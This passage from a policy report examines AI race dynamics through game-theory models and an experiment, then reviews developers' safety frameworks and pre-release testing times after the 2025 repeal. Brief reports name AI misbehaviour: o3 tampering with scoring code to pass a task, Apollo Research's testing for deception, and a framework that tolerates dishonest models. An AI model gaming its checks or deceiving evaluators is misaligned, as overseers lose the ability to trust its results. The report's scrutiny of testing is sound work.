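| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk of disaster. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With the relative importance of capability at μ = 6 and enmity at e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

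Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised that information increases the risk of disaster. In their model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no team's capability, including their own, but it is not always highest when they know every team's capability. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

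The number of competitors also matters in later models. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that always cuts corners and so wins, which widens the range of conditions that call for regulation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. If three labs coordinate, it is 6 percent. These figures depend on assumptions, including that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so the comparisons are more useful than the percentages themselves. The most useful comparison is with three labs whose chance at the prize does not depend on speed. They face a 12 percent chance of catastrophe even without coordinating, so nearly all of the extra danger from three labs racing rather than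 coordinating comes from the contest for the prize.

### When rivals can respond to each other

Armstrong and colleagues model a race that ends after each team makes one choice, but real developers release one model after another and can react to their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and they ask when firms would do so without government intervention.

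Safety research in their game advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race at top speed, profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only g·(α − β), but without the risk. Pacing together therefore pays better once the effective rate of disaster from racing exceeds

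(1 − g)·(α − β).

If racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year and safety research moves half as fast, slowing down to match it would reduce the firms' annual profit growth by 10 percentage points. Both would still be better off slowing down if racing carries a risk of more than about 10 percent a year.

Two competing developers may race because a firm that speeds up alone gains from its own progress while its rival makes none. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low and that, of the two, only pacing is an equilibrium when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can be an equilibrium. A rule could do the most good in that middle range, by moving both firms from racing to pacing. In the model, the firms also ignore any harm to other people.

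Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The older result that knowledge is dangerous comes from a different game, in which each team chooses only once and can use knowledge of its rivals only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that interact repeatedly can use that knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up. AI developers are closer to this repeated game, which is an argument for public disclosure, though not for confidential reports like those Biden's Commerce Department proposed.

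### An experiment with paid players

People may not behave as these models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

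In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, Unsafe paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1; against a rival who chose Unsafe, they paid 2 and 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

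Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. These payoffs imply the following average earnings, in units, for players who make the same choice throughout a nine-round race:

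| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In the 60 percent version, a player who always chooses Safe earns more than one who always chooses Unsafe if the rival always chooses Safe, but less if the rival always chooses Unsafe. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player earns even more by choosing Unsafe just once. That player takes the whole prize at a ninth of the maximum risk, and earns about 99 units on average even in the 90 percent version.

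Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. In the 10 percent version, which they added later, people chose Unsafe more often by about a third of a standard deviation. This difference only just reached statistical significance.

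The findings about rivalry come from analyses done after these predictions failed. The clearest is that players tended to copy their rival's last choice. In a simple statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. In a fuller model, the ratio was about 1.9 for players who had just chosen Safe themselves. But in a model that also allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

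The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In one statistical model, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). This effect was not significant without a control for first-round choices. In the simplest model that included race position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this was not significant either.

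The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people reckless, because everyone in it had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and they acknowledge that players could harm only themselves. The session took about 20 minutes, with bonuses of at most £5. A company has customers, employees and lawyers who may object to a risky launch, and it may also have billions of dollars at stake in being first. The tendency to follow a rival is the finding most likely to apply to companies, since two leading developers have put a similar response in writing.

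### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, commits the company to having safeguards in place before it releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. But OpenAI said in the announcement that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

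OpenAI said that before adjusting its safeguards, it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI gave "shifts in the frontier landscape" as its reason for allowing adjustments, and its framework cites the growing number of labs producing frontier models. The reasoning seems to be that OpenAI protects few people by withholding a dangerous capability that anyone can already get from a careless company.

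This argument has some merit, but OpenAI itself would judge whether its conditions had been met. The least careful company at the frontier could also give every other company with such a clause grounds to relax its safety requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics of the new framework focused on this clause. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews.

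Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

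Anthropic's own commitments differ most clearly from its recommendations for the industry when a model could help expert-backed teams create new biological weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of misuse, and to give policymakers ideas for detecting such threats. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the model.

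Anthropic says it loosened its promise because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to a sentence quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. This resembles the public-information race of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The promise therefore lapses when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

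How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an author who takes significant responsibility for the change says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But the author accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause alone. In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic also commits to meeting the industry-wide standard when it can be confident that its relevant rivals are doing the same. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, only lets it do less if a rival does less.

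These competitor clauses weaken the protection of California's SB 53, because a company that uses one to relax its safeguards is arguably still following its own framework. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties in California and the EU, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Competition could most easily weaken those extra practices.

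The January 2025 repeal is unlikely to have caused either clause directly, since it ended only a reporting duty. But the lack of a common rule is part of Anthropic's argument. The company writes that third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice, and it mentions national regulation as one possible form of oversight.

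### The argument about China

Politicians similarly argue that China will take the lead if the United States regulates its developers. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to win was to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in January 2025 that Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest, so each government can cite the other as its reason not to slow down.

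Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this view the Regulation Sacrifice in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri cites the Stanford AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead in AI. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's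 $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to techniques spreading through cheaper training, published models and researchers who change jobs.

These figures can hide a real difference in ability, because scores on a test like MMLU bunch together as models approach full marks. The comparison also does not cover the race since early 2025. More importantly, a short lead can support arguments for or against deregulation. If China is only a few months behind, racing gains America little lasting advantage, but a rule that delays every American model by six months could also erase that lead. Much depends on how valuable a few months' lead is, and Abiri accepts that sacrificing oversight could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

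On whether rules slow developers down, Abiri draws mostly on other fields:

- IBM reported that adopting shared standards for documenting data cut the time it took to clear outside data by 58 percent.
- Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision, which cut the time to authorization by 40 percent compared with its usual process.
- The typical review of a new drug by the US Food and Drug Administration fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

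The examples show that good design makes regulation faster, but not that regulation causes no delay. IBM was describing its own data management, not a legal duty. The British scheme was quicker than ordinary authorization, but a 9.9-month review would be a very long wait for an AI model.

Abiri notes that China has had binding rules for generative AI, including security assessments, since 2023. Sacks was therefore wrong to imply that China leaves its developers alone. The rules held up Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months, which suggests that approval before release can cause serious delay. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. Beijing had also dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules to help the industry grow.

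The argument that regulation helps China compete is stronger against some rules than others. Waiting six months for a license could cause a developer to lose its lead, but it is hard to see how the reporting duty that Trump repealed held any developer back.

### Rules that bind every rival

Deregulation could affect safety even if developers race with or without federal rules. A reporting duty doesn't change the rewards for coming first, but a rule can change how much safety a developer has to give up in order to compete. For example, if every developer must test for four weeks before launching, no developer loses its place by testing for that long.

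Armstrong and colleagues did not include a minimum safety level in their model, but adding one shows how much it matters how many teams the rule covers. In the case of five teams that know nobody's capability, with e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 without a rule. A regulator could require 0.8 from some or all of them, leaving the rest to choose whatever level suits them best.

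| Teams under the rule | Each regulated team's chance of winning | Each free team's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 60% |
| One | 8% | 23% | 51% |
| Four | 17.5% | 30% | 26% |
| All five | 20% | – | 20% |

A rule that holds all five teams to a safety level of 0.8 cuts the danger by two thirds without changing any team's chance of winning. Each team is better off because its AI is twice as likely to work if it wins. But no team would choose 0.8 alone, since its chance of winning would fall from 20 percent to 8 percent. Anthropic describes this problem in its policy.

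When the rule covers only four of the model's five teams, the fifth gains an advantage, but the chance of disaster is still less than half of what it is with no rule. An American law that did not cover Chinese developers might likewise be worth having. The model may overstate the benefit of partial coverage, though, because it assumes that all five teams are equally strong on average and that only the first AI can do any harm. In practice, a careless developer that finishes second can still release something dangerous.

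Experts seem to think that policy can reduce this pressure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. They rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe. They put the chance that these dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent if organizations and governments continued as they were, and below 10 percent with practical countermeasures. These figures are opinions, not measurements, and the countermeasures went beyond regulation.

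Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told Axios that the companies are to blame for "the race condition" because they stalled regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. His claim is hard to test, but it partly fits the models, because a promise relieves the pressure on a rival only if the rival trusts it, and a law with penalties is easier to trust.

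The old reporting duty and the White House Accord do little to restrain the race between developers. The California and New York laws do more because they bind several rivals at once. If Congress overrode those state duties without replacing them, American developers would lose the closest thing they have to a common domestic minimum, and each would have more reason to worry that its rivals were skipping safety measures.

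## Testing, disclosure and release timing after the 2025 repeal

Researchers can treat President Trump's revocation of Biden's order on January 20, 2025 as a natural experiment, comparing developers' behavior before and after an event the researchers did not arrange. The comparison is weak evidence of the repeal's effects because the order had required developers only to report to the Commerce Department. If developers tested or published less after the repeal, the loss of that requirement could explain the change only indirectly, for example if they concluded that nobody in government would hold them to their earlier promises.

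Critics complained in 2025 that developers were testing for less time, running worse tests and publishing less about them. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because any one could be true without the others.

### Releases before and after January 2025

Developers reveal little about how long they test their own models, so the best evidence with dates concerns the outside groups that examine some models before release. These include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior; and the British and American government institutes (UK AISI and CAISI). The blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the access periods that companies and testers disclosed. The blogger, miclchen, used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table combines these periods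 with the known delays in publishing system cards.

| Release | Time outside testers had before launch | Delay before the system card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Up to 7 months, counted from when OpenAI began recruiting experts | None reported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | None reported |
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | Up to about 2.5 months | About 6 weeks or more |
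| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR: 6 days | None reported |
| *Order revoked, January 20, 2025* | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR: about 1 week | None reported |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: 7 days | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | No period published | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1, April 14, 2025 | No period published | No card |
| o3, April 16, 2025 | METR: 15 days to 3 weeks | None reported |
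| Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | No period published | 42 days |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR: 3 weeks | None reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI: 7 days | None reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 19, 2025 | METR: 2 weeks | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI: 8 days; CAISI: 1 week | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI: 3 working days; CAISI: 1 week | None reported |
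| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group: 8 days | None reported |

These periods measure different things. A tester who gets a model seven days before launch may spend only part of that time testing it, and some of OpenAI's experts may have joined the GPT-4 work late. The delay for GPT-4o is inferred from its system card, which describes testing that continued until late June 2024, about six weeks after launch.

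METR's access to OpenAI's models offers the fairest comparison because the tester and developer stay the same. METR had six days with o1-preview, four months before the repeal. After the repeal, its access increased to seven days with GPT-4.5, at least 15 with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If outside testing at OpenAI shrank from months to days, it did so by September 2024, while Biden's order was in force.

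METR also kept its access to other developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists four evaluations done in partnership with developers before the repeal and eight since, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR published its report on GPT-4o almost three months after the model's launch, but its report on GPT-5 on launch day.

At Anthropic, by contrast, external testing time may be getting shorter. UK AISI had seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. All three models were released after the repeal, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

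Most of these periods are also short by EU standards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it received 20 business days before launch. The developers' own testers may have had more time.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

The Financial Times reported on April 11, 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing and o3 had days. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

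Five days later OpenAI released o3, and METR published a note saying it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time", a phrase quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR did not mean that it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model, according to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. The same article relays the Financial Times' finding that some testers had less than a week for one major launch. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI uses many testers and does not give them all the same access.

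OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If he is right, OpenAI could release a model sooner without making it more dangerous. Outsiders could check this only if they knew how many of the problems that slower methods used to catch are also caught by the automated tests.

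GPT-4's six months of testing is also a high baseline for comparison, because testers had to invent many of their methods, while those who tested o3 could reuse what they had built for o1. But testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into testing, according to a source quoted by Windows Central. A one-week test would have missed those capabilities unless the newer methods are much faster.

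There is good evidence that some testing at OpenAI got shorter, although it comes largely from anonymous sources and compares o3's testing period with an unusually long one. There is no comparable account of how long other developers spent on testing before and after the repeal.

### Whether the tests got worse

The most specific complaint about the quality of testing concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specially chosen data. Testers fine-tune a model to find out how dangerous it could become if someone wanted to use it to make a biological weapon, for example. OpenAI had committed to customized tests of this kind, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentions that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gives no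 such result for newer models. OpenAI answered that there is no standard requirement to fine-tune and that it follows best practice. If it did skip the step, it may have underestimated how dangerous its newer models could become, which is a more serious failing than finishing tests early.

A former OpenAI employee also objected that testers were examining checkpoints, versions of a model saved before training ends. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In its system card for o3, OpenAI says it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but the METR evaluation it describes used the earlier versions.

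METR's account of its o3 evaluation suggests why having less time makes testing worse. METR used only simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and expected that more effort would have produced better performance. A rushed evaluation like this tends to make a model look less capable than it is. But METR had the same problem before the repeal. After its work on o1-preview in September 2024, it wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the models could do.

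Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 is the clearest case of a deadline preventing a test. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of the model on January 24 and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment.

Other evidence points to broader testing. OpenAI gave early access to o3 to METR, Apollo Research, the cybersecurity firm Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes. The two institutes had also jointly tested o1 in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), so the American institute kept its voluntary access to OpenAI's models after the repeal. METR's short evaluation also produced useful findings, including that o3 tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 runs of a task to speed up a computer program.

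The evidence that tests got worse is more mixed than the evidence that they got shorter. OpenAI may have dropped a demanding test while adding several outside testers. Nobody has compared how many dangers the old and new procedures would find in the same model.

### Late and missing reports

Three releases in the six months after the repeal came out without the usual safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 days later, on April 16. According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google said it publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. The public could already use the "experimental" version, so the label did not protect anyone from its risks.

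The card was short, and Google promised a fuller report later. Fortune noted that experts had also criticized Meta's card for its new Llama 4 model as thin. In August, Fortune reported, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. Google had nevertheless tested the model for dangerous abilities, so the evidence in this case supports a complaint about disclosure but not about missing tests. The AI Agent Index records Google DeepMind's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach its warning thresholds for autonomy.

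OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI later started a public Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal results more often.

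A business choosing between GPT-4.1 and o3 in April would have wanted a report on GPT-4.1's test results, whether or not the model was at the frontier. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, which tests whether a model resists known tricks for getting round its safety training. OpenAI's card for o3, released the same week, gives that model 0.97. GPT-4.1 did much better on tricks collected from human testers, scoring 0.96.

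xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 with no safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, which is 42 days after the release. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its own customers, found it "less aligned" than other models it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content.

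The model card that xAI published with its new safety framework was its first, according to the blogger ailabwatch in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI had released Grok-1.5 and Grok-2 without model cards in 2024, while Biden's order was in force, so this practice predates the repeal. The framework allowed xAI to deploy a model that was dishonest in up to half the cases on one benchmark. ailabwatch objected that this benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

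Google had made its reporting promises voluntarily, at the White House in July 2023 and at the 2024 summit, and the repeal did not cancel them. A change of government may still have made such promises feel less pressing.

### Two measures across companies

Individual cases can mislead, so it helps to look at two indices that grade many companies. The indices use different methods and disagree about the direction of change.

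*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its data sources, the computing power it used and how it evaluates risks. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. All five American frontier companies that were scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points.

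Some of this fall comes from the method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators in 2025 and set stricter standards for several of them. The list of companies also changed, and two newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14 each. In 2024 every company scored had submitted a report written for the index, which prompted many new disclosures. In 2025 several companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not submit one, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

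The index also covers much more than safety. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. They usually disclosed their safety evaluations, though often in too little detail for an outsider to repeat them.

The second index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), measures safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the published grade is the average of their grades. The institute is a campaign group, and another panel might grade differently.

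| Company | Country | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, December 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | −5 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | −14 | C+ | C |
| Google | US | −6 | C | C |
| Meta | US | −29 | D | D+ |
| Amazon | US | −2 | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | US | First scored in 2025 | D | F |
| Mistral | France | −37 | Not graded | F |
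| Z.ai | China | Not scored | D | D− |
| Alibaba | China | First scored in 2025 | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | China | First scored in 2025 | D | F |

In the 2024 edition of the Safety Index, which predates the repeal, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By December 2025, OpenAI had risen to C+ and Google DeepMind to C. The safety grades of leading American developers rose while their transparency scores fell.

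The grades then slipped, and the panel's comments were harsher than the grades. Reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) sees this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative. But companies can weaken promises about the future while improving the tests they run now. The panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader evaluations and outside testing.

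### Whether the repeal was the cause

If the repeal caused a decline, the decline should start after January 2025, but several signs appear earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-4o eight months before the repeal, and staff were already complaining that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said, as quoted by Windows Central. GPT-4o's system card was also late, and METR had its six days with o1-preview while Biden's order was still in force.

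AI progress had also sped up before the repeal. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The speed-up began nine months before Trump took office. Faster progress makes each week of delay a bigger disadvantage, which can lead developers to shorten testing under any government. It also means more launches. OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but in 2025 it released GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within nine months.

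These dates show that the repeal didn't start the hurried testing at OpenAI, but it could have made an existing trend worse. The cluster of missing and late reports between March and July 2025 is consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that Google and OpenAI were racing each other that spring and xAI had never published a card.

A second test is whether developers that the order could not cover changed in the same way as American ones. If they did, something other than the repeal probably contributed. The French developer Mistral lost 37 points for transparency, more than any of the five American companies, which lost 11 points on average. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai received lower safety grades in July 2026 than in December 2025, as did OpenAI and xAI.

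This evidence only weakly suggests that the repeal was not the cause. Mistral is a single company, and its fall may be partly due to not submitting a report. The Safety Index grades from July and December both came after the repeal. Only one Chinese company, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), was in the 2024 edition, and its grade stayed low while those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose. Outside-testing periods don't help either, because METR tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models without the companies' involvement.

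The third test would compare changes after the repeal at American companies that the order had covered with changes at those it had not. The difference would be the effect of the repeal, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. The data do not allow this comparison because Commerce did not name the companies above its reporting thresholds. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were probably among them, but the membership is too uncertain for researchers to measure a small effect reliably.

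The uncovered companies also differ from the covered ones. IBM, which probably trained no model above the threshold, scored 95 for transparency in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. It sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies disclose much more than those serving consumers. Disclosure would probably have changed differently in the two groups even if Biden's order had survived.

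Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much each company prioritizes it, not on pressures common to the industry. The repeal was a common pressure, so one would expect it to push covered companies in the same direction by similar amounts. Amazon's loss of 2 points and Meta's loss of 29 do not seem to fit that pattern, though a company already inclined to secrecy might respond more strongly than others.

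The government may have better evidence. Developers' answers to the Commerce Department's 2024 survey would show which tests they ran while the order was in force. If the department asked the same companies the same questions again, it could compare their testing before and after the repeal without relying on what they chose to publish.

### Whether California's disclosure law reversed the decline

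Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. If weak legal duties caused the late reports of 2025, this stronger duty should have made reports since then more timely and complete.

xAI is the most useful case because it started from nothing. After the late card for Grok 4, it published xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. It was therefore publishing regularly before SB 53 took effect, perhaps because of the criticism it had received or in preparation for the new law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, cites a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company also published a card for its next major model, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model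 Card*.

The Safety Index panel lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F even though the company had published more documents. The Future of Life Institute says that xAI's evaluations have "gaping holes" and that no procedure connects a failed test to a decision about release. A company could satisfy much of a disclosure law by publishing reports like xAI's.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines under American and European law approached. Some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a launch. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect on what the companies published, but SB 53 and the EU's AI Act arrived close together, and the index cannot separate their effects. Mistral had no full safety framework when the panel graded it, and it received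 the lowest score of the nine companies. European law alone had not been enough to make it produce one, although the European Commission could not yet impose fines.

SB 53 did not lengthen outside testing either, at least at first. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 five weeks after the law took effect, and UK AISI had three working days to test it, the shortest period in the table of releases. This is unsurprising because the law sets no minimum testing time.

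SB 53 should most affect releases like those of spring and summer 2025. A developer that now waited 42 days to publish its report on a new frontier model would risk a penalty. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 would also be harder to use, because the law defines a frontier model by computing power, not by the developer's judgment. But a developer could still release a model trained below the threshold without a report, even if the model scored as badly as GPT-4.1 did on StrongReject.

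## Government review before release in 2026 and its effect on launch dates

Federal oversight partly returned in June 2026. If deregulation leads developers to release models sooner, this should have delayed releases. Only a few models were subject to the new oversight that summer, but their release dates are better documented than testing times around the 2025 repeal.

### From Mythos Preview to the June order

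In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to it because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of previously unreported vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the news alarmed officials in Washington and that the White House, which had tried to minimize regulation, began to back some safety measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about the financial sector, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns.

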